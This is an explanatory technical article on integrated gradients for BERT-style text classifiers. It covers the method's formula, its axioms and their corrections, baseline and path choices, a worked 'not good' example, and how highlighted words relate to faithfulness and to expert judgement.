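# Integrated gradients for text classifiers, and how highlighted words are checked against expert judgement

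## Text classifiers, highlighted words and the two questions asked about them

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a neural network's output for a particular input. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published it in 2017. When applied to a text classifier, it gives each word, or piece of a word, a number for its contribution to the output, and software usually shows these numbers by colouring the text. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* describes a classifier that reads CT reports for signs that cancer has returned, and gives "metastasis" as an example of a term that scores positive and "no evidence of" as one that scores negative.

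Such a picture raises two questions. Did the classifier rely on the coloured words? And would an expert, here a radiologist, accept those words as reasons? People often confuse the two questions, and much of the research on highlighted text makes little sense unless the reader separates them.

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, sound or unsound medical study. Many classifiers belong to the family of BERT, a network that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, the general design behind today's large language models, but it is far smaller and outputs a label instead of a written answer. Such models remain in use because they are fast and cheap. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts a decision by a specialised model at 10 to 70 milliseconds,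 compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model, which can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. He adds that the gap depends heavily on hardware and model size. To build a BERT classifier, developers first train the network on a large amount of unlabelled text and then fine-tune it, which means adjusting all its weights on labelled examples of the task.

### From a sentence to a probability

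A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The film review "A fun movie. 7/10", for example, becomes seven tokens. *Classifier Language Models* (2025) prints the output of BERT's tokenizer for phrases from film reviews, from which one can work out that "movie" is number 3185 and that "7/10" becomes three tokens: 1021 for the 7, 1013 for the slash and 2184 for the 10. Tokenizers also split unusual words. *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure* gives the example of "extubated" in hospital notes, which becomes "ex", "tub" and "ated", so a method that scores tokens will give that one word three scores. The tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of the text and another at the end, which brings the film review to nine tokens.

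The network then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The standard version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token, and training sets their values. The network adds further numbers to these to encode the token's position, since "7" before "10" means something different from "10" before "7". The review is now a grid of nine rows and 768 columns. The row for "fun" doesn't yet contain any information about its neighbours, so apart from the position numbers it would be the same in "no fun at all".

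The grid passes through twelve layers. In each one, an attention mechanism computes, for every position, how much weight to give to every other position, and blends the rows accordingly. A small network then transforms each row separately. By the last layer, the row that started as "7" has taken in information from the slash, the "10" and the "fun". This mixing lets the classifier handle negation and context, but it also makes explanation hard, because a row near the top of the network no longer represents a single token. Methods that score tokens therefore usually go back to the embeddings, where each row still represents one token.

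For the decision itself the classifier needs only one row, the final one at the start marker, as *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes. Call it h. For each label c the classifier has a learned list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, and it computes

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result z_c is the logit, the raw score for that label. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

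p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose the review gets a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The probability of "positive" is then about 0.95. If the first logit rises from 2 to 4, the probability rises only to about 0.99. Because a word can add a lot to the logit and almost nothing to the probability, anyone explaining a classifier has to choose which of the two to explain.

### What a gradient shows about a token

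One way to estimate how much "fun" contributed to that logit of 2 is to delete the word and run the classifier again. Using gradients takes less computation, since one backward pass through the network covers all the tokens.

For a function of a single number, the derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. A gradient is the same thing for many inputs: a list of rates, one for each input number. If f is the logit for "positive" and x_i is the embedding of token i, then ∂f/∂x_i is a list of 768 rates. Add a small change δ_i to each embedding and the logit moves by roughly

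Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) · δ_i

A token's embedding is made of numbers that can change by any amount, whereas no text lies a hundredth of the way from "fun" to "dull". The classifier receives "fun" only through that token's embedding, so if the logit changes quickly with those numbers, it is sensitive to what stands in that position. Rates of change near zero mean that small changes to the embedding hardly affect the logit.

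This still leaves 768 numbers, but a reader wants one. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, add up the absolute values of the rates, which measures how sensitive the logit is but not whether it rises or falls. Other methods keep the sign. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts six versions of the plain gradient method alone, which differ in how they add up the rates and whether they start from logits or probabilities.

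A more basic difficulty is that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while the person asking usually wants to know what would happen if the word were removed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that the gradient is a good estimate of the effect of removal only where the model is nearly linear between the two inputs, and nothing in ordinary training makes it so. When a classifier gives its answer a very high probability, the gradients may be close to zero even at the words responsible for that probability. Integrated gradients is designed to avoid this problem by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, to the real text.

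### Attributions and highlights

An attribution is a number assigned to a token for its contribution to the model's output. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) writes a text as a list of tokens t_1 to t_T, the classifier's score for the label it picked as f(t), and the tokens' attributions as φ_1 to φ_T. If the attribution method keeps the sign, a positive number means that the token raised the score and a negative number means that the token lowered it. Each attribution applies to one occurrence of a token in one text, so if "fun" occurs twice in a review, it gets two attributions, which may differ.

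A highlight is an attribution shown to a reader as colour. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), a paper on classifying Alzheimer's patients, uses green for positive and red for negative, a common choice. Researchers make several decisions before turning scores into colours. In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) add up the scores of a word's pieces to score the whole word, and discard negative scores because they find them ambiguous. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* rescales the scores before display. If each text is rescaled separately, the deepest green in one document may represent a much smaller score than the deepest green in another.

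Five alternatives to integrated gradients come up repeatedly in the evidence. LIME hides random subsets of the tokens, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as attributions. SHAP estimates how much the output changes, on average, when a token is added to different subsets of the others. Attention weights are read directly from the layers, and a token scores high if other positions gave it a lot of weight when the layers blended their rows. Gradient times input multiplies a token's gradient by its embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the tokens, keeping the total constant.

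These methods can give quite different explanations of the same decision. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP and integrated gradients on one classifier, which labels medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. Over 80,901 tokens from 200 studies, the two sets of attributions had a correlation of 0.367. Some disagreement is expected, since the methods define "contribution" differently. But a reader normally sees the highlights from only one method, with no indication that another would have highlighted other words.

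### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the difference between the two questions. It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other.

Film reviews are the standard example. Ross and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, to classify reviews from the website IMDB, and it got 95.9% of test reviews right. They then searched for small edits that would reverse its decisions. One review praised the depth of the characters and the "outstanding acting abilities" of the cast, and ended with "7/10". Changing only the 7 to a 4 made the classifier call it negative. In the 902 reviews that an edit of at most 5% had flipped,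 ratings such as "4/10" and "10/10" were among the tokens that the edits removed most disproportionately.

The classifier learned this from the way the IMDB data is labelled. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) explains that the labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. Reviews with 4 or fewer stars are labelled negative, those with 7 or more are labelled positive, and those with 5 or 6 get no label. A written "7/10" therefore reveals the label. It is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it.

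A faithful highlight of that review would put much of its colour on "7/10". A film critic would reasonably reject it, because a rating gives a verdict but no reason for it. A highlight that coloured only "outstanding acting abilities" would satisfy the critic but omit the token that could reverse the classifier's decision.

It is less clear how common this shortcut is. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) tested an older kind of classifier on the bare phrase "Rating x/10" and found that its prediction jumped from wholly negative at 6 to wholly positive at 7, but only 0.7% of the reviews ended in such a rating. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched automatically for shortcuts and confirmed none that their sentiment classifiers exploited. Their search covers only patterns that a language model proposes and that then pass a statistical filter,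 so it could miss a rare one. The example shows that faithfulness and plausibility can differ, but not that every sentiment model relies on the score instead of the rest of the review.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons. The more sensible the explanation looks, the less likely the judge is to question it. They also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. That seems right, but anybody could still test the explanation with an experiment, such as changing 7/10 to 4/10 and running the classifier again.

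Highlights that help users make better decisions are not necessarily faithful. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented cases, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They think the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

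A researcher who finds that highlighted words overlap well with human judgement can't assume that they are also faithful to the model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether the two properties go together in three language models that had to decide how two sentences relate logically. They measured how far the top-scored tokens overlapped with words that people had marked, and separately how often those tokens preserved the model's prediction better than random tokens did. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak link, and their attributions came from attention and gradients rather than from integrated gradients.

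### Who wants experts to check highlights

Clinicians are the most frequent audience. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* describes a system that predicts patient risk from doctors' notes. Highlights would let clinicians verify that the model attends to relevant findings and help the hospital satisfy regulators. In *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, a radiologist scored words 1, 0.5 or 0 for their influence on the choice of scan, as a human counterpart to the integrated gradients scores. Auditors of automated lending want to know whether words that reveal a protected characteristic lead to refusals. Content moderators want to know whether a harmless post set off the filter because of abusive language or just because it mentioned a group of people.

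All of these people are inspecting the model, so for them faithfulness has to come first. If a clinician approves an unfaithful highlight, the model may be basing its prediction on something else entirely.

Other experts hope to learn about the world from the highlights. Şerbetci and colleagues worked with more than 72,000 German applications for care benefits, in which assessors write notes and assign a level of need. The assessors rely on hand-written lists of criteria, and nobody knows how complete these lists are. A classifier's highlights might reveal circumstances that should be added. A phrase that surprises the expert could be the valuable one, so marking a highlight down for being unexpected would defeat the purpose. The highlight must be faithful, and the pattern the classifier found must also hold outside its training data.

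Social scientists have a third use for highlighted words, which is to check what a classifier measures. Wankmüller (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis*, treats the classifier as an instrument for measuring things like populism or political attitudes, valid to the extent that it reproduces the codes people would assign. A classifier can be highly accurate and still detect something that merely accompanies populism in the sample, which highlighted words may reveal. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) had readers mark the passages in crime reports that shaped their view of a suspect's guilt, then used integrated gradients to see whether the model drew on similar words. Wankmüller notes that people are not very reliable coders of text, but keeps them as the standard because no better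 one is available.

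## How integrated gradients gives each token a score

To show how a gradient can vanish at a feature that mattered, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others as they are. In the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x grows from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0, even though only x could have changed the output.

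A text classifier's output flattens in a similar way. For the film review with logits of 2 and −1, the probability of "positive" rises by only 0.045 per unit of the "positive" logit, compared with 0.25 when the classifier is undecided. Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes this cause of flattening, but units inside the network can also level off.

Integrated gradients avoids this by including the part of the path where the output still changes. With a baseline of 0, the path in the small network runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the path's length, 2, gives x a score of 1, equal to the change in the output.

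### The formula and its axioms

For an input with many numbers, the score of number i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the output to explain, x is the input and x' is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average rate at which F changes with number i along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in number i. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the same calculation in 1974, and economists use it to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

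Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment they trusted to show that their scores were good. Altering an image's top-scored pixels may lower the network's output only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. Comparing the scores with boxes that people draw around objects can also mislead, because the network may be using the background. The researchers instead listed properties that any attribution method should have, which they call axioms, and looked for a method that has them.

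The plain gradient lacks a property called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, sensitivity requires that feature to get a non-zero score.

Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, however differently they are built. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes. Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't, and neither does DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline. Both replace the gradients inside the network with differences over a larger step, and these don't combine across layers as gradients do. Sundararajan and colleagues see this as a defect because training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on the starting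 weights.

However, the axiom limits how faithful the scores can be. Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. If two classifiers reach identical outputs by different internal processes, integrated gradients gives them the same scores, so those scores can at best be faithful to how the output depends on the input.

Under completeness, the scores must add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

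Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x')

The proof takes three lines. Write s(α) for the output at a point on the path. The chain rule gives its rate of change, and the fundamental theorem of calculus turns that rate back into a difference:

s(α) = F(x' + α(x − x'))

s'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i

F(x) − F(x') = s(1) − s(0) = ∫₀¹ s'(α) dα = Σ_i IG_i(x)

The last step swaps the sum and the integral, after which each term of the sum is the formula for one score.

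Sundararajan and colleagues claimed completeness for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions aren't enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under two stricter conditions. The output may change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and the gradient must exist at almost every point of the path itself. The path needs its own condition because a function such as max(x, y) is differentiable almost everywhere but has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line x = y, which a path could follow. This problem doesn't arise in BERT because its activation function, GELU, is smooth.

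For integrated gradients, sensitivity follows from completeness. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, because x_i − x'_i is zero. If only one feature differs, its score must therefore equal the whole change in the model's output. The 2017 paper treats sensitivity as following for any method that satisfies completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) correct this in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, because another method could satisfy completeness and still assign the change to a feature that is the same in the input and the baseline.

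### Running the method on a transformer

For text, the path has to run through the embeddings, because a number halfway between two words' vocabulary IDs would stand for an unrelated word. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the company's explanation software, therefore applies the method to the output of the embedding layer.

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the logit of the label that the classifier picked.
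2. Build the baseline. Seldon replaces every ordinary token with the padding token, a filler that brings texts to equal length, and looks up its embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings made of zeros.
3. Interpolate. For m steps, make m grids of numbers, where grid k lies k/m of the way from the baseline to the text.
4. Run each grid through all the layers, and compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every number in the grid. For the nine-token film review that makes 9 × 768 = 6,912 rates per grid.
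5. Average each rate over the m grids.
6. Multiply each average by the difference between the text's number and the baseline's number at that place.
7. Add up the 768 products that belong to one token. The sum is the token's score.
8. Add up the scores of all tokens and compare the total with F(x) − F(x').

Steps 3 to 6 replace the integral with a sum:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

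Adding up each token's 768 products preserves completeness, because it only groups the terms of the total. If the film review has a logit of 2 for "positive" and the baseline has a logit of 0.2, the nine token scores add up to 1.8. Seldon leaves the start and end markers unchanged in the baseline, so their scores are zero and the scores of the seven ordinary tokens add up to 1.8.

One of Seldon's examples is the sentence "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", which a small model related to BERT classifies as negative. "Dislike" gets a positive score and "love" a negative one, because the scores measure how much each token contributes to the output for "negative". A reader who expects a positive score to mean a positive word will misread the colours. Seldon also computes the scores for the probability, not the logit, so they cannot add up to more than 1.

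Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network, whose output changes less smoothly, needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to make the comparison in step 8 every time and to increase the number of steps if the totals disagree. The check catches only errors in the total, so it misses cases where one token's score is too high and another's is too low by the same amount.

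The scores can show when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Sundararajan and colleagues trained one to identify what type of answer a question calls for. As expected, the words "how many" counted as evidence for a numeric answer, but the name "Charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer.

### "Not good"

A model with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let g be 1 if the word "good" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let n do the same for "not". The output stands for the "positive" logit:

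F = 2g − 3gn

F is 2 for "good" alone, 0 for "not" alone, and 2 − 3 = −1 for "not good". The baseline is the empty text, (0,0), where F is 0.

On the straight path from (0,0) to (1,1), both g and n equal α. The rate of change for "good" is 2 − 3n, which is 2 − 3α on the path. Its average as α goes from 0 to 1 is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The rate for "not" is −3g, which is −3α on the path and averages −1.5. Each input moves by 1, so these averages are the scores. They add up to −1, as completeness requires.

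| | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, exact | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | +0.47 | −1.53 | −1.06 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| F with the word minus F without it | −1 | −3 | −4 |

The second row uses the sum from the procedure with m = 50, which takes the gradient at the far end of each interval. Both gradients fall steadily along the path, so the sum underestimates their averages. The average of k/50 for k from 1 to 50 is 0.51 instead of 0.5, which makes the scores 0.47 and −1.53 and the error in the total 0.06. For this model the error is 3/m, so 300 steps would reduce it to 0.01. Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval would give the exact answer here, as would the Gauss-Legendre rule that Seldon uses, whose points and weights are designed for smooth functions.

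The +0.5 for "good" combines contributions from the model's two terms. The term 2g involves only "good", so "good" gets all of it. The term −3gn is an interaction, because it has an effect only when both words are present. Integrated gradients gives each word half of it, −1.5. "Good" therefore scores 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, and "not" scores −1.5.

Lerma and Lucas explain the equal split by drawing the path inside a square, with "good" on the horizontal axis and "not" on the vertical. For the product gn, the share of "good" is the area under the path and the share of "not" is the area above it. A straight path from corner to corner cuts the square in half, so the shares are equal. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the general rule for products of powers of the inputs, with each input measured from its baseline.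 Each input's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. Both exponents are 1 in gn, but if the interaction were g²n, the share of "good" would be two thirds.

One argument for splitting the interaction equally is that neither word produces any of the −3 without the other, so there is no obvious reason to assign more of it to either word. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, gives the same scores here. It averages each word's contribution over the orders in which the words could be added. If "good" comes first, it adds 2, and "not" then subtracts 3. If "not" comes first, it adds nothing, and "good" then subtracts 1. The averages are 0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not".

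Most readers of English would probably say instead that "good" is positive and "not" reverses it. This suggests scores of 2 for "good" and −3 for "not", which also add up to −1. Another reader might ask what "not" did to a text that already contained "good". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar product and show that moving the baseline to such a text gives all the credit to the input that changed. For "not good", the scores would be 0 for "good" and −3 for "not". Sarpong and Commey consider both answers valid, each for its own comparison.

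The last two rows of the table show a problem that is harder to dismiss. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises F from −1 to 0, although many people would take a green "good" to mean that the classifier would rate the text lower without the word. Gradient times input exactly matches the effect of deleting each word, even though it violates completeness and counts the interaction in full for both words. It matches because this model is linear in each word taken separately, which a transformer is not. Still, the example shows that scores can satisfy completeness and mislead a reader about deletion.

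A single score for the phrase "not good" might serve the reader best. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension, Integrated Hessians, that scores pairs of features and keeps the same total. But a text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, far too many to show as colours on words.

### Is it the only method that satisfies the axioms?

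The straight line is only one possible path from the baseline to the input. By the same proof, any smooth path between them gives scores that satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues call methods that use such paths "path methods", and they made two claims to justify choosing the straight line.

They first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and an axiom often called dummy. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Dummy requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function doesn't depend. Their proof relied on a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing costs.

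Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn show that the claim is false as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost of a project and that nobody pays a negative share. But a classifier's output can fall when a word such as "not" is added, and attributions can be negative. Without Friedman's assumptions, paths that double back also satisfy all four axioms, although the theorem was supposed to exclude them. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. For smooth models, the only methods that then remain are path methods whose paths never double back, and averages of them, such as the Shapley value.

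The second claim was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives equal scores to any two features that play the same role in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample. The condition applies only where the two features have equal values, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and still preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line because of it.

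Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that integrated gradients is unique under several sets of axioms. Among methods that use a single path that never doubles back, it is the only one that satisfies symmetry and doesn't depend on units of measurement, so that converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the scores unchanged. A second set keeps completeness, linearity and dummy and adds a rule for comparing features: if the output responds at least as strongly to one feature as to another everywhere between baseline and input, the first must get at least as high a score per unit of change. A third set uses the rule for sharing out products and a continuity condition. They still think it unlikely that any one method is best for all purposes.

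These theorems are sound, but they give limited support to highlights on text. They apply to the separate numbers in an embedding, 768 for each token, while a reader looks at words. The symmetry axiom rarely applies, since two numbers in a trained embedding will hardly ever play exactly the same role. Even with the axioms, intuition doesn't settle every case. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller number all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. The researchers concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

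Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the axioms exclude too much. They prove that any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property gives scores equal to a gradient multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero if the model is linear, and for methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, they bound it by how strongly the model curves. They conclude that such methods may inherit the known faults of gradient times input, and they would keep only linearity. The argument is weaker for a transformer, because the bound also grows with the number of inputs, which is already 6,912 for the short film review, and so allows scores far from gradient times input. Even in "not good", which has only two inputs, the interaction between them changed the sign of one score.

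### What completeness and linearity can't guarantee

Compare the model F = 2g − 3gn with a simpler one:

G = 0.5g − 1.5n

F and G both give 0 for the empty text and −1 for "not good". Integrated gradients also gives the same scores for both, +0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not". But deleting "good" from "not good" raises F's output by 1 and lowers G's by 0.5. Someone who sees only the highlights can't tell which model produced them.

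*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how general this problem is. It considers a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature changes within some range around its present value. The user must choose between two possible answers, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, from the attributions alone. The theorem holds for every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

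The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain, for any behaviour the user has in mind within that range, models that behave that way there and continue outside it as piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but small classes such as linear models don't, and for linear models the attributions do reveal the behaviour.

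Given these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has that behaviour and that score for the feature. For example, if a model depends on a single feature, completeness makes the feature's score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Changing the function somewhere between the two points can raise or lower the output at the baseline while leaving the function near the input unchanged. So two models can have the same score for the feature even if, near the input, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls.

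It follows that no rule for reading the scores is reliable for all models in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a rule by its specificity, the probability that it correctly keeps the first answer, and its sensitivity, the probability that it correctly switches to the second. Both refer to the worst case over all the models. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin flip, which ignores the model altogether, already achieves equality.

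They explain what this means for two common uses of the scores. One is advising people how to change a decision, for example whether a higher credit score would help a loan application. A positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature increases the output. The other use is checking whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The output may still depend on a feature whose score is zero. For sufficiently small changes to the watermark, the plain gradient correctly shows whether the model responds. Integrated gradients may not, because its scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline.

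The theorem is about guarantees, so the scores may still be informative for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing on both tasks in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. None of the datasets contained text, and single pixels are a harder case than whole words.

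The theorem also doesn't cover every question readers of highlighted text might ask. A word can't change by a small amount, so the natural question is often what would happen if it were removed. If removing it means replacing its embedding with the baseline's, the baseline falls inside the range in question and the second half of the first assumption fails. The score then gives exactly the right answer for a model without interactions between words, but it may not for a model with them, as the "not good" example showed.

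Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about the model, then querying it until the answer is clear. This can take many runs. They calculate that finding out whether a 5% change in ten pixels moves the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. Deleting words from a short text takes far fewer. The film review has seven ordinary tokens, so deleting each token and each pair of tokens takes 28 runs, fewer than the 50 gradient computations that Seldon uses for one set of scores. A review with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, but so may the half-blended embeddings on the path from the baseline.

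## How baseline, path and summation change the scores

Two researchers can correctly apply integrated gradients to the same classifier and sentence and still get different scores. They may even find that different words mattered most, because the name covers a family of procedures. They can choose different baselines, and the path from the baseline to the text doesn't have to be straight. The method also produces one number per embedding dimension for each token, for example 768, and researchers can combine these into a single score in different ways.

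### Choosing a baseline

In the "not good" model, F = 2g − 3gn, the baseline was the empty text (0, 0), and "good" scored 0.5 and "not" −1.5. If the baseline is instead a filler token whose embedding lies halfway towards "good", it becomes (0.5, 0). Along the path, g is then 0.5 + 0.5α and n is α. The rate of change for "good" is still 2 − 3α, which averages 0.5, but g moves only half as far as before, so "good" scores 0.25. The rate for "not" is −3(0.5 + 0.5α), which averages −2.25, and n moves by 1, so "not" scores −2.25. The scores add up to −2, which matches the change in F from 1 at the new baseline to −1 at the text. Both baselines pass the completeness check, so passing it doesn't show that a baseline is a good choice.

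Most studies of text use the zero vector, the padding token or the mask token as the baseline. The mask token is the placeholder that replaces words the network is trained to predict during BERT's pre-training.

Whichever baseline they choose, researchers usually keep the start and end markers unchanged, as Seldon does. The classifier's decision depends on the row at the start marker, so a baseline without the markers changes more than the wording. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, used a zero baseline and found that integrated gradients put too much weight on the start marker in a positive film review.

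For photographs, a black image is an obvious baseline to represent the absence of input. Padding is a less suitable equivalent for text because software normally hides it from the attention mechanism, so training doesn't shape its embedding. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that an untrained embedding could lie very close to some words and far from others. The zero vector has the same problem. A classifier returns a logit for a text made of zeros, but training doesn't make that logit represent the absence of words.

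Enguehard recommends the mask token as the baseline, because the network has been trained to handle it in place of any word. He tested this with comprehensiveness, an erasure test that removes the highest-scored words, here the top 20%, and measures how far the prediction changes, with a larger change being better. Replacing padding with the mask token raised the score of integrated gradients in all nine combinations of three classifiers and three collections of film reviews. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, comprehensiveness on IMDB reviews rose from 0.186 to 0.534.

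Madsen and colleagues generalize the argument, holding that an attribution is valid only if the model's training covered the altered inputs that define it. They built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet this condition. They trained it to restore texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens had been replaced with the mask token, so its training covers partly and wholly masked texts. They argue that fine-tuning with masks can make an existing model meet the condition too.

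An ordinary BERT classifier only partly meets the condition. BERT's pre-training masks about 15% of the tokens and fine-tuning usually masks none, so a text made up entirely of masks is still unlike the texts it was trained on. Integrated gradients also takes nearly all its gradients at blends of the mask token and a real token such as "good", which training with masks doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues avoid these blends by dropping the path. They define a token's attribution as the logit for the full text minus the logit with that token masked.

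### Paths that stay near real words

A point 40% of the way from padding to "good" is not the embedding of any token and may not be close to one, so the gradient there may say little about how the classifier handles language. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes near real words. For each word in the text, their procedure works backwards to the baseline:

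1. Start at the word's embedding and list its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as the anchor. One version takes the neighbour that step 3 would move least. Another takes the one with the most numbers already between the word's value and the baseline's.
3. Keep those numbers of the anchor. Replace each of the others with the word's own value, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline, where m is the number of points on the path. The result is the next point.
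4. Repeat the search from the anchor until the path is complete.
5. At each point, multiply the gradient by the distance to the next point, number by number, and add up the products along the path.

Completeness still holds, apart from the error of replacing an integral with a sum. That error is harder to reduce than on a straight line, because a larger m makes the path longer rather than finer. Sanyal and Ren therefore insert midpoints between existing points. With m = 30, three rounds of insertion reduced the average error from 4.9% to 1.9%.

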